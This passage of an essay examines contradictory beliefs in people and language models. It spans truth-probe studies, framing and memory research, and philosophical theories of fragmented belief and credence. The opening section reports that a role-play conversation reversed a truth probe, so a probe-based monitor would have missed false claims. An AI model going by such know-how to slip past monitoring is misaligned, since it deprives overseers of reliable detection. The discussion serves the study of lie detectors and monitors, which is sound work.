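The choice of claims probably explains much of the difference. A prompt that describes Darwin's life and manner contains no argument for the aether, so the aether is more like the general facts in Lampinen and colleagues' study, which also held steady. In the chakra conversation, by contrast, the model repeatedly asserted things close to what the questions asked. Schouten and colleagues found signs that training a model to follow instructions makes it more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own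 assessment.

Where the probe was read may also matter. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is a complete claim, and in the user's turn it isn't the model's answer to anything. A bare "Yes" means nothing without the question, and the activations there may reflect whether the current speaker would say "yes". Sturgeon and colleagues checked for a similar confusion and found that the direction separating what a persona would accept from what it would reject was almost at right angles to their truth direction, so their probe was measuring something other than what the persona would accept. Their results also changed little when they put the statements in the model's own turn. This is evidence against the turn as the explanation, but it doesn't test the difference between a full statement and a one-word answer.

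Stories had only a weak effect on the truth direction, which suggests that openly marking fiction protects it. That would fit the results for named personas. But opposite day was also openly marked, and it reversed the original probe. The stricter probe doesn't settle the question, because its training included opposite day. Openly marking a role may protect the truth direction less when the role requires the model to give wrong answers.

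The most likely interpretation is that a model keeps its ordinary assessment of most facts while it plays a role, and that the direction Lampinen and colleagues measured partly reflects which answer suits the role. The changes in stated belief that Geng and colleagues found after long conversations could have the same cause, but nobody has run both tests on the same model with the same claims. It would also help to train a new probe on questions about chakras within the chakra conversation. If it found a direction that gives the usual answers both there and in an empty context, the model would have kept its usual assessment in a form that the original probe missed.

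Even then, someone would have to decide whose belief the probe should recover. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a model's default belief as the stance its helpful assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. In practice, this means giving the same answer in five samples. An answer given in character counts as a lie if it contradicts the default belief. This definition is workable for a test, but it assumes the Assistant's beliefs are the model's. If each persona within a conversation is instead a separate believer, the self-proclaimed god in the chakra conversation could be sincere.

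The reversal is a problem on either view for anyone who wants to use a probe as a safeguard. A monitor that stopped the conversation whenever the probe scored the model's statement as false would have let the claims about chakras through. Correcting the model by editing its activations could also go wrong. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing Gemma's activations in one direction made it more likely to say "yes" when nothing came before the question, but more likely to say "no" after the chakra conversation.

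## How people keep conflicting beliefs apart

People also contradict themselves when the situation changes. Suppose a doctor tells patients that antibiotics don't cure colds, then takes leftover antibiotics at home when she catches a cold. She may keep what she knows at work out of her mind because the conflict would upset her, which is compartmentalization as a psychological defence. She may have no settled view about her own cold and make one up on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Or she may have stored two conflicting beliefs, one that becomes active at the hospital and another at home, without any wish to keep them apart.

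Cognitive dissonance, which is often confused with these explanations, is the discomfort people feel when they notice that their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. This discomfort pushes them to change something, so it helps explain why contradictions disappear. It can also explain why contradictions last, but only if people avoid the discomfort by not thinking about the conflict.

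A colleague could learn about the cause of the doctor's contradiction by pointing it out to her. If she is defending herself, she will probably change the subject. If she has stored two beliefs, she should be surprised and then correct one of them. If she makes up her view each time, she may agree with the colleague today and take the antibiotics again next winter.

### Discomfort and defence

In 1959 Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had 71 male students spend an hour on tedious tasks, such as turning pegs. They then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks more highly than those who got $20. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, but that the students who got $1 had no such excuse, so they reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been interesting.

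Attempts to replicate this kind of result have had mixed success. In a study published in 2024, 39 laboratories asked students to write an essay for a policy they opposed. The students' attitudes moved towards the policy more than after a neutral essay, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a larger shift when people feel free to refuse, but the laboratories found no such difference. People seem to adjust their attitudes to fit what they have said, but dissonance may not be the reason.

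It is also unclear which conflicts cause dissonance. "I smoke" and "smoking is bad for me" don't contradict each other, yet many smokers find the combination uncomfortable. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, suggest that the contradiction involves a belief about oneself. On this view, smokers believe both that only an idiot would smoke knowing the risks and that they are not idiots. Bendaña and Mandelbaum point out that dissonance usually makes people like a group more after a painful initiation, but that people with low self-esteem don't show this effect.

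There is less evidence that people compartmentalize as a defence, because a researcher has to show a motive as well as a separation. Much of the evidence comes from clinical work and from studies of how people mentally organise their good and bad traits. People with post-traumatic stress disorder, for instance, tend to keep the two further apart than others do. This research is about self-image, so it does little to explain why someone would hold two conflicting views about antibiotics.

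### The same choice in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. Another 155 chose between 400 deaths for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The two versions offer the same outcomes, but 72 per cent of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22 per cent of the second.

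Each student saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently given the other version.

The effect has replicated many times, though it is usually smaller. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave the problem to about 6,300 people in 36 samples and found a statistically significant effect in 86 per cent of the samples. The overall effect was about half the original size, equivalent to a gap of just under 30 percentage points instead of 50.

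Part of the effect comes from what the question leaves out. "200 people will be saved" doesn't specify what happens to the other 400, so someone could take it to mean "at least 200". The versions would then offer different outcomes, and people could reasonably answer them differently. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) tested more precise wording in *Exactly*, and the effect survived. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested descriptions that spelled out every outcome of both options. In a sample of 1,697 American adults, people took the risk in 25 per cent of choices about gains and 35 per cent of choices about losses. With the usual wording, the figures were 24 and 48 per cent. Complete descriptions therefore reduced the gap from 24 percentage points to 10.

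None of this requires conflicting beliefs about the disease. A student could expect the certain option to leave 200 survivors and 400 deaths in both versions, and still dislike it more when the question mentions only the deaths.

### Language as a reminder

Viorica Marian and Ulric Neisser (2000) interviewed bilingual people who had grown up speaking Russian and later moved to the United States, and asked what memories a series of words brought back. People were more likely to recall events that had taken place in the language of the interview. A second experiment varied the language of the interview and the language of the words separately, and both affected which memories people recalled. Later studies found similar results with speakers of other languages.

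A bilingual person can give conflicting answers in two languages even when their memories don't contradict each other. If someone asks whether schools are too strict, the answer may depend on whether the person thinks of a school in Moscow or a college in America, and the language of the question may affect which one comes to mind.

Language can also change how people weigh the same facts. Boaz Keysar and colleagues (2012) found that the framing effect in the disease problem disappeared when people read the problem in a foreign language. Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) found that people were more willing to push one man off a footbridge to save five others when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. Later meta-analyses support a modest average effect that varies with the task. A common explanation is that a foreign language stirs weaker emotions. If so, the effect reflects a difference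 in feeling or reasoning rather than a separate set of beliefs for each language.

### Intuitions beneath later learning

Young children tend to think that the Sun goes round the Earth, that plants are not alive and that air is nothing. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, tested whether such ideas survive in adults who have learned the science. They asked 65 students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Childhood intuition and science agree on half of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagree on the rest, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun".

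The students made more mistakes when science and intuition disagreed, in all ten areas of science. In astronomy, they were right 83 per cent of the time when the two agreed and 66 per cent when they disagreed. They were also slower by 0.1 to 0.6 seconds in every area, and the delay was statistically reliable in eight of the ten. The delay mostly remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers, so ignorance of the science can't fully explain it. The students apparently had to overcome the intuitive idea to give the scientific one.

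Some of the statements are disputable, which may have inflated the error rates. For example, "Fire is composed of matter" counts as false, although a flame consists largely of hot gas. People may also take longer to judge counterintuitive statements simply because they rarely come across them.

The basic result has replicated well. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, found a delay of about 0.12 seconds with new statements about life and matter. After a seven-minute lesson on one of these subjects, students' accuracy on its counterintuitive statements rose from 81 to 92 per cent, but the delay shrank no more than it did in the other subject. The paper also reviews studies in which science professors show the same delay, and others in which people with Alzheimer's disease return to childhood answers even when they have plenty of time. Michael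 Barlev found that Christians were similarly slower and less accurate on statements where doctrine conflicts with ordinary intuitions about persons, such as "all beliefs God has are true".

A person who pauses before correctly saying that the Earth goes round the Sun has not contradicted themselves. Whether they also believe that the Sun goes round the Earth depends on what counts as a belief. The old idea slows their answers and sometimes causes mistakes, but they would reject it on reflection.

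### Viruses and witchcraft

Sometimes people openly accept both a scientific and a supernatural explanation of the same thing. Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman (2008) asked children and adults in South African communities about the causes of AIDS. Many accepted both biology and witchcraft, and adults were at least as likely as children to mention witchcraft, so learning about viruses had evidently not replaced that belief. Researchers have found similar combinations in other countries and on other subjects, such as death, so the general finding is well supported. Shtulman and Young report that people are more likely to describe death as the end of bodily functions in a medical setting and as a spiritual change in a religious one.

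Biological and supernatural explanations of an illness don't have to conflict. In a 2012 review, Legare and colleagues describe people who combine the two, using a virus to explain how someone fell ill and witchcraft to explain why it was that person and not a neighbour. The explanations conflict only if someone gives both as the full answer to the same question.

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici used the term "cognitive polyphasia" for the use of different, even contradictory, ways of thinking in different parts of life. In a study in the Indian city of Patna, middle-class people tended to mention traditional treatments for mental illness when they talked about private and family life, and modern psychiatry when they talked about public life. Studies like this describe particular communities, mostly through interviews, so they seldom produce an exact result to replicate. Researchers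 also can't easily separate what people believe from what they think is appropriate to say.

### Opinions that change between interviews

In the 1950s, researchers interviewed the same Americans about politics several times over four years. Many switched sides on an issue from one interview to the next, although national opinion hardly changed. Philip Converse concluded in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on such questions and answer more or less at random.

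John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people have several considerations on each side of an issue and answer from whichever ones are on their minds at the time. The same person may oppose more health spending after reading about a wasteful hospital and support it after visiting a sick friend.

Other researchers attribute the instability of people's answers to the questions. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues (2008) averaged people's answers to many questions on the same subject and found that the averages were much more stable than the single answers. Smolin and Wilder similarly use many answers to estimate one latent belief in a model. Many surveys have found that single answers are unstable, but researchers disagree about why.

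Small changes to a survey can have the effect that Zaller and Feldman describe. Klein and colleagues repeated an old experiment in which Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they were first asked about letting American reporters into communist countries. The earlier question presumably brought fairness to mind. The effect replicated overall, but it was small and reached significance in only 36 per cent of the samples. They also repeated a 1941 test in which 62 per cent of people said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent said it should forbid them. This effect replicated in nearly every sample and was much larger than in the original.

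People will even defend opinions they never gave. In a Swedish experiment that Bendaña and Mandelbaum discuss, researchers secretly reversed some of the statements people had agreed with, for example by changing "permissible" to "forbidden". Many didn't notice and went on to justify the opposite view. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these people held both attitudes. A simpler explanation seems to be that they trusted the altered form and came up with reasons to fit it.

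### Contradictory conspiracy theories

Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton reported in 2012 that students who agreed more strongly that Princess Diana had faked her death also tended to agree more strongly that she had been murdered. They found a similar correlation between the claims that Osama bin Laden was still alive and that he had died before American forces raided his house. They argued that this was because people who distrust official accounts will accept almost any alternative.

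The correlation doesn't show that anyone believed both theories about Diana. Suppose 100 people rate each theory from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Number of people | "She was murdered" | "She faked her death" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |

The two columns have a strong correlation of 0.63, even though nobody agrees with both theories. This is because most people firmly reject both, while those who believe one reject the other less firmly. Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues (2023) found in four studies that such positive correlations come mainly from people who disbelieve both theories, so they are poor evidence that believers hold contradictory beliefs.

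Finding both theories plausible can also be reasonable. Someone who is sure the official account is false may think there is a 60 per cent chance of murder and a 40 per cent chance of a faked death.

### Fragments or a single store

Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that many findings of this kind result from the way people store beliefs. They argue that the mind stores beliefs in separate fragments, and that people normally use and update one fragment at a time. On their view, the mind automatically repairs contradictions within a fragment, but two fragments can contradict each other for years. They reject the view that beliefs form a single web, in which every belief is available at once and changing one belief changes all the others that conflict with it.

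Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that a new place usually opens a new fragment, and that returning to the place makes the fragment active again. If two conflicting fragments become active together, they merge, and the weaker belief is lost or moves elsewhere. The same belief may also have copies in several fragments. This would explain why a belief can come back after someone has apparently given it up, since the correction reached only one copy. It would also explain why people cling to the belief that they are good or clever, which may have a copy in almost every fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum call the details speculative and suspect that the truth lies between a single web of beliefs and separate fragments.

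One of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's main examples is an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994). People read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that the room where the fire started contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the next said that it did not. Over 90 per cent later remembered the correction, but 90 per cent also referred to the paint or gas when they answered questions about the fire, such as why it had spread so quickly. Many later studies have found the same effect. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that people stored the original message and the correction in different fragments, and that questions about causes activated the fragment with the original message.

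They also cite conditioning experiments. If an animal learns in one room that a bell means food, and unlearns it in another, it will often respond to the bell again when it returns to the first room. This effect is robust in animals and people, though a response to a bell may not be a belief.

Their third piece of evidence comes from Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), who asked people to guess such things as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, a result that a preregistered study confirmed in 2014. If both guesses have the same average squared error and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies that squared error by

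(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging therefore helps whenever ρ is below 1. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the two guesses must come from different fragments, because someone who used everything they knew for the first guess would have nothing independent to add in the second.

But the guesses could also come from a single store if people retrieve only a few relevant facts each time. The question and the surroundings would act as cues, and a belief that doesn't fit the cues would stay out of mind. This would also explain the warehouse fire, since a question about the cause of thick smoke is more likely to remind people of paint than of the message that there was no paint. It would explain conditioning too, if the first room brings back what the animal learned there.

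A memory experiment that Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite shows how hard it is to tell the accounts apart. Almut Hupbach and colleagues had people learn a list of objects and, later, a second list. When the researchers reminded people of the first list just before the second, people later mistook many objects from the second list for part of the first, but did not mistake objects from the first list for part of the second. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the reminder reopened the first fragment, so the new objects went into it. But in 2011 Per Sederberg and colleagues reproduced the same pattern with a model of memory that has no fragments, only links between each object and the context in which people learned it.

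Bendaña and Mandelbaum concede in a note that they see no important difference between having two stores of information and being able to use only one, and having one store and being able to use only half of it. They also say they have no idea how to find out whether poor access comes from how the mind organises information or how it searches.

The claim about merging is easier to test. The delays Shtulman and Young found suggest that the scientific idea and the childhood intuition are both active when someone answers. If active fragments merge and the weaker belief drops out, the conflict should fade with use, but professors who have taught the science for decades still show it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that the intuition only moves to another fragment and keeps coming back, but their account would then make few firm predictions.

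### What carries over to models

The human studies suggest several explanations for a model's conflicting answers other than conflicting beliefs. A prompt in Russian may bring out different parts of a consistent body of information, as a Russian interview does. A model asked about a wealth tax may form an opinion from whatever the wording suggests, like Zaller and Feldman's voters. Separate storage is also possible, since Howe and Wingate's small models learned the same content separately for each artificial language. As the Princess Diana example shows, a tester who finds that a model's ratings of two contradictory claims rise and fall together should check whether the model ever accepts both.

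Some of the human measures don't transfer to models. A pause is a sign of conflict in a person, but a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question is. A tester can, however, give both versions of the disease problem to the same model hundreds of times, in conversations that have no effect on each other. This is nearly impossible with people, because someone who has just answered one version will remember it on reading the other, which is why most framing experiments compare separate groups.

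People and models differ most in what happens after a contradiction. The doctor remembers at home what she said at the hospital, so she can notice the conflict and, if it bothers her, may resolve it for good. A model without stored memory starts each conversation from scratch. It can't compare today's answer with yesterday's, and nothing in these studies suggests that it would feel any discomfort if it could. A user who points out a contradiction may get consistent answers for the rest of the conversation, as Filbry and colleagues found when they asked related questions in one chat. But the weights stay the same, so the next user can get the original contradiction. Some chatbots now save notes from one conversation for use in the next, but the model can use them to catch a conflict only if they include the earlier answer and it compares that answer with the new one.

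## When divided belief is rational

People often hold conflicting beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether this is always a failure of reason. A much-discussed example comes from David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), who once believed three things about Princeton, where he taught:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east-west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north-south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

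By "roughly" Lewis meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the angle between the street and the railway would be at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, so the third would be false. The beliefs are contradictory only when all three are combined.

### Why the contradiction doesn't spread

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose someone believes that Nassau Street runs east-west and also that it doesn't. The first belief implies that either the street runs east-west or pigs can fly. The second belief rules out the first option, so it follows that pigs can fly.

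Lewis obviously didn't believe everything. Some logicians would explain this by rejecting a rule of inference, such as the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". Lewis kept the rules and suggested that he never used all his beliefs at once. They formed overlapping fragments, each consistent, and he used different fragments in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Lewis counted himself as believing whatever any single fragment implied. No fragment implied all three claims, so he never believed the contradiction. Once he put the three together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both run northeast-southwest.

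On this account, someone can believe A and believe B without believing "A and B", because they may belong to different fragments. The separation also blocks useful inferences. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan describes a friend whose television went off in a power cut and who then went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same power. The friend's beliefs about electricity were true and consistent, but the friend didn't use them together.

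Robert Stalnaker reached a similar view in 1984. He treated a belief state as the set of possible worlds the believer hasn't ruled out, so a person believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. Lewis's three beliefs are not all true in any possible world, so a single state containing them would be an empty set, and he would trivially believe everything. Stalnaker therefore allowed one person to have several belief states. In a passage quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, he adds that someone can be in two stable states at once, without switching back and forth, and display them in different kinds of situation. Egan adapts an example of Stalnaker's in which a man plays chess expertly but sincerely gives his friends terrible advice about the game. The task, as well as the place, may therefore determine which fragment a person uses.

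Egan objects that attributing one inconsistent set of beliefs to Lewis, though it might seem simpler, would explain very little. It is hard to say how someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible would act, and people in Lewis's position don't behave strangely all the time. They act on one sensible map by the street and on another by the tracks.

### One mind with several credence functions

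In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) extend the idea from beliefs to credences. In their model, a person has several credence functions, which assign probabilities to claims. Each function is tied to a choice condition, a type of situation in which the person has to decide something. The person should choose the option with the highest expected value according to the function for the current condition.

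Suppose Nora is planning a garden party for Saturday. She has noticed that most Saturdays this autumn have been wet, but she has heard a forecast that this one will probably be dry. She remembers the wet Saturdays when she sees the soaked lawn at home, and the forecast when she hears her colleagues' weekend plans at the office.

| Claim about Saturday | Credence at home | Credence at the office |
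|---|---|---|
| It will rain | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| It will not rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| It will be windy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It will rain and be windy | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| It will rain or be windy, or both | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A tent costs $30 to hire, and without one, rain would ruin $60 worth of food. At home, Nora's credence in rain is 0.7, so she expects to lose 0.7 × $60 = $42 without the tent and should hire it. At the office, her credence is 0.4, so she expects to lose only $24 and shouldn't. Each choice is rational given her credence at the time.

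Elga and Rayo require local coherence, which means that within each condition the credences must obey rules such as

P(not A) = 1 − P(A),

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Both of Nora's columns meet the requirement. At home, for example, 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.8. The two columns don't have to agree with each other to meet it.

Elga and Rayo apply the rules only to sentences the person is attending to, because a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. If a single credence function had to respect every obvious step, it could never give a step's conclusion a lower credence than its premise. Anyone certain of the first line of a proof would have to be certain of the last. Spreading the steps over different conditions avoids this demand, since a person can see that each step holds when attending to it without seeing what the steps together prove.

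Even local coherence is demanding. Elga and Rayo give an example from Sinan Dogramaci in which someone thinks about whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. Local coherence requires that person to know at once that the probability of an ace or a heart is 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52 = 16/52. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adapts another objection from Bjerring and Tang. If two obvious steps are available in the same condition, a coherent person counts as having drawn the conclusion the steps jointly support, even if the person can't see it. Such failures seem to come from limits on how people process information they have at hand.

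### Do fragments explain anything?

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Norby adapts Lewis's example to a man called Magellan, whose directions fit some of his beliefs on one occasion and a conflicting belief on another. A defender of fragments will say that a different fragment was active each time. But Norby argues that calling a fragment active only means that it guides what the person does. The explanation then amounts to saying that when Magellan is disposed to act as if the streets are parallel, he is disposed to act as if they are parallel.

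Fragments would explain more if they were real compartments in memory, but Norby doubts that psychologists have found any suitable ones. Memories in the same system can respond to different cues. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses but none about spiders, even if one system stores both. According to the abstract of *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, fragments threaten to be either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Bendaña and Mandelbaum accept the risk of refutation by treating fragments as part of how the mind stores information.

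Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, instead make no claim about the mechanism, just as ordinary decision theory makes none about how the brain realises a credence. They require the conditions to be narrow enough to fit the person's behaviour and broad enough to describe it systematically. This is the best answer to Norby, because a description in terms of fragments can then be wrong. If we have seen Nora make only one choice at home and one at the office, two columns of credences explain nothing. But the same columns also predict whether she will bet on rain, buy charcoal for a barbecue or tell a neighbour to bring an umbrella. With ten such decisions in each place, two credences for rain have to account for twenty choices. If, at home, Nora hires a tent because she expects rain but also bets heavily on a dry Saturday, the table is probably wrong. Norby's criticism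 would apply to a theorist who kept the table by adding a new column for every decision.

A drawback of this answer is that a table of this kind doesn't explain why Nora forgets the forecast at home. We need the psychology of memory to explain that.

Norby also argues that fragments make it hard to distinguish believing something from merely going along with it. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know that the tooth isn't gold, but I talk as if it were to keep the conversation going. If believing something only means acting as if it were true in some circumstances, then I believe that the tooth is gold. One way to tell the two apart is to raise the stakes without changing the situation. If you offered me a serious bet during that conversation, I would refuse to bet that the tooth was gold, whereas Magellan would rely on his directions to get somewhere that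 mattered to him.

### A sure loss

The best-known argument that a person should have the same credence everywhere is about betting. Imagine a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains on Saturday. At home, Nora's credence in rain is 0.7, so she considers 70 cents a fair price for the ticket. At the office, her credence is 0.4, so she considers 40 cents fair. A trader who knows this can sell her the ticket at home for 70 cents and buy it back at the office for 40. She has lost 30 cents and no longer has a ticket, so the weather makes no difference. (Strictly, she is indifferent to both trades, but she would be glad to buy at 69 cents and sell at 41, for a sure loss of 28.)

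A loss like this isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. If Nora had first heard the forecast on her way to work, selling for 40 cents would have been sensible. But the trader couldn't have relied on her selling at that price, because the forecast might have predicted rain and raised it. In the original case, she learns nothing between the two trades, and anyone who knows her habits can plan the loss in advance.

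One reply is that Nora may never receive both offers. She could even profit from her divided credences if someone sold her the ticket at the office for 40 cents and bought it back at her home for 70. If the price were 55 cents everywhere, she would buy at home, sell at the office and break even. The second offer might also remind her of what she paid that morning and lead her to reconsider. These points weaken the argument, but divided credences can lose Nora money even when nobody is trying to exploit them. For example, she may lose a deposit each time she books the tent at home and cancels it at the office.

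Another reply is that losing money doesn't make a belief irrational. A belief should fit the evidence, and someone who never bets could have the same credences as Nora and lose nothing. Defenders of the argument answer that the loss only exposes the real fault, which is that Nora puts two values on the same ticket even though she knows the same things both times.

Measuring how far credences are from the truth makes the same point without money. A common measure is the squared error. If it rains, a credence of 0.7 has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The table compares Nora's average error over the two places with the error she would have if she used the midpoint, 0.55, in both.

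| Credences | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 at home and 0.4 at the office | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| 0.55 in both places | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |

If both places count equally, the single credence does better whether or not it rains. This is a better argument for unity than the bet because it concerns the accuracy of Nora's beliefs and doesn't depend on which bets anyone offers her. It doesn't show that 0.55 is the right credence, since she might settle on 0.45 if she considered the wet Saturdays and the forecast together. It also assumes that she can unify her credences without effort or other drawbacks.

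### Unreliable sources and limited memory

Egan argues that a divided mind can limit the damage done by unreliable ways of forming beliefs. Suppose a man can't help believing the advertisements he sees, and one of them convinces him that a herbal pill cures infections. If his mind were fully unified, this belief would combine with all his others and affect everything he does, so he might throw away his antibiotics. If the belief stays in a fragment of his mind that guides only his shopping, he wastes some money but still takes his medicine.

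Egan considers someone whose evidence strongly supports a claim, and compares a unified mind that rejects the claim with a divided mind that accepts it in one fragment and suspends judgement in another. The divided mind responds better to the evidence, but a unified mind that accepted the claim would do better still. Egan's argument therefore applies to people who can't stop themselves from forming bad beliefs. Someone who could simply disbelieve an advertisement would not need to confine belief in it to one fragment.

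Egan also considers a student who becomes convinced in a philosophy class that nothing causes anything else. The student can't play billiards on that basis, so it may be rational to rely on the philosophical belief in the seminar and the ordinary belief in the game. This example is less convincing, because the student may only be going along with the philosophical claim. If the student wouldn't rely on the claim for anything important even during the seminar, it looks more like my remark about the gold tooth than like one of Lewis's beliefs.

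A second argument for division is that minds are finite. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the structure of human memory*, holds that we can't properly judge whether someone's actions are rational without a theory of their memory, including the trade-offs of dividing their beliefs into compartments. As Elga and Rayo summarise it, people have to find relevant memories quickly, so they need a small short-term store that they can search fast, though not exhaustively. The information available to them then depends on their circumstances.

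Someone with 10,000 beliefs has about 50 million pairs of beliefs to check for conflicts. Checking pairs would not have revealed Lewis's mistake, which involved three beliefs, and there are about 167 billion sets of three. Checking them all at a thousand sets a second would take more than five years, and some contradictions involve four or more beliefs, so it would not be sensible to try.

Limited memory justifies some divisions better than others. Egan points out that a driver in Baltimore doesn't need to think about the streets of New Brunswick, and is doing well if only beliefs about Baltimore's streets come to mind there. A driver who could remember each city's streets only while in the other city would be doing very badly. Nora's division is poor by this standard, because the forecast is just as relevant at home as at the office.

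### The preface paradox

Inconsistent beliefs can also be reasonable when nothing is hidden from view. In a paradox that David Makinson described in 1965, an author believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that the book probably contains a mistake. Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and the author is 99 per cent sure of each. The probability that all of them are true is

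0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the author should be 63 per cent confident that at least one is false. With 300 such claims, this rises to 95 per cent. If believing something means having a credence above 0.9, the author of the longer book believes each of the 300 claims and also believes that one or more of them is false. These 301 beliefs can't all be true.

The author's credences are coherent, so a trader couldn't use them to guarantee a profit. The inconsistency appears only when we turn the credences into plain beliefs. Lewis gave up two of his beliefs once he put all three together, but the author can read the whole book with the preface in mind and still have no reason to drop any particular claim.

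Lai (2025) argues in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* that rationality and consistency don't really conflict when an author believes every claim in a book but says in the preface that some are mistaken. An ordinary author has a divided mind, Lai says, so the demand for a single consistent set of beliefs doesn't apply. An author with perfect memory and unlimited powers of logic would have no grounds for doubt and wouldn't write the preface. This second claim is hard to accept, because a historian who perfectly remembers a forged letter can still be wrong about who wrote it, and logic won't reveal the forgery. Lai notes that it would be absurd to add such a preface to a book with only two claims whose justifications the author vividly recalls. But the small number of claims is enough to explain this, because if each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance of a mistake is only about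 2 per cent.

The paradox is therefore a strong argument against requiring all of someone's plain beliefs to be consistent. But it gives little support for having different credences in different situations, since the author's credences stay the same throughout.

### When to put the pieces together

Someone with a divided mind can often repair it by thinking, but thinking takes time. Elga and Rayo therefore treat thinking further as a choice, made by weighing its expected benefits and drawbacks. In their example, Dr. Watson can pay £5 for a bet that wins £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. He works through the sentence's three parts one at a time and finds that they amount to "it is sunny", "it is not both sunny and windy", and "it is windy". These can't all be true, so he declines the bet. In the model, what he learns at each step becomes available in every condition,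 so his mind becomes less divided as he thinks.

Some conflicts aren't worth this effort. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, gives the example of someone who picks up inconsistent beliefs about welding from a lecture and will never think about welding again. Johnston holds that other conflicts need settling by a deadline. Nora's does, because she has to decide about the tent before Saturday. If considering all her evidence would bring her credence in rain to 0.45, her expected loss without the tent would be $27, which is $3 less than the cost of hiring it. Saving $3 is worth a minute's thought before she books, but not an afternoon's.

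## Telling a defect from proper sensitivity to context

Divided beliefs can be reasonable, so a tester who finds two conflicting answers still has to decide whether anything is wrong. Six questions based on the studies and arguments already cited can help, though no single source lists them all.

1. Is the difference larger than sampling noise and harmless rewording would produce?
2. Do the two prompts ask about the same proposition?
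3. Does one context contain evidence that the other lacks?
4. Is one of the answers a performance and not an assertion?
5. Do both answers come from the same believer?
6. If a real conflict remains, could the developer defend the difference to both users if they saw both answers?

Any of the first four questions can show that there is no conflict. The fifth shouldn't end the inquiry, because a wrong answer can harm a user no matter who holds the belief. The sixth is whether there is a reason for the difference that holds for both users, not whether both would be pleased.

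### Words that change the question

Some words make the second question hard because what they mean depends on the situation. If users in Oslo and Cairo both ask "Is it raining here?", the right answer can be "yes" for one and "no" for the other. "Legal" similarly means legal under the law of some place. A 16-year-old can legally vote in national elections in Austria but not in Germany, and users in both countries can ask about this in the same German words.

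Whether someone counts as "tall" depends on who they are being compared with. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the example of Malik, a five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

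A tester can put a word like "your", whose reference depends on who is being addressed, into a question without noticing the problem. The factual part of *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* has 70 questions in four languages, such as "What is your country's name?" An answer counts as biased by the language of the question if, for instance, the model names South Korea when asked in Korean. But a language model has no country, so "South Korea" in Korean and "Japan" in Japanese aren't conflicting claims about one fact. GPT-4 often replied that it was an AI and had no country, which seems the best answer.

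### Do a model's words have a definite meaning?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that when a speaker calls someone "tall", the speaker's intention settles the comparison group. They think language models have no such intentions, so when a model outputs "Malik is quite tall", nothing settles what the sentence means unless the comparison group comes from the user's prompt. They extend the argument to every word. On their view, a model's output has only "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If so, no two outputs strictly contradict each other.

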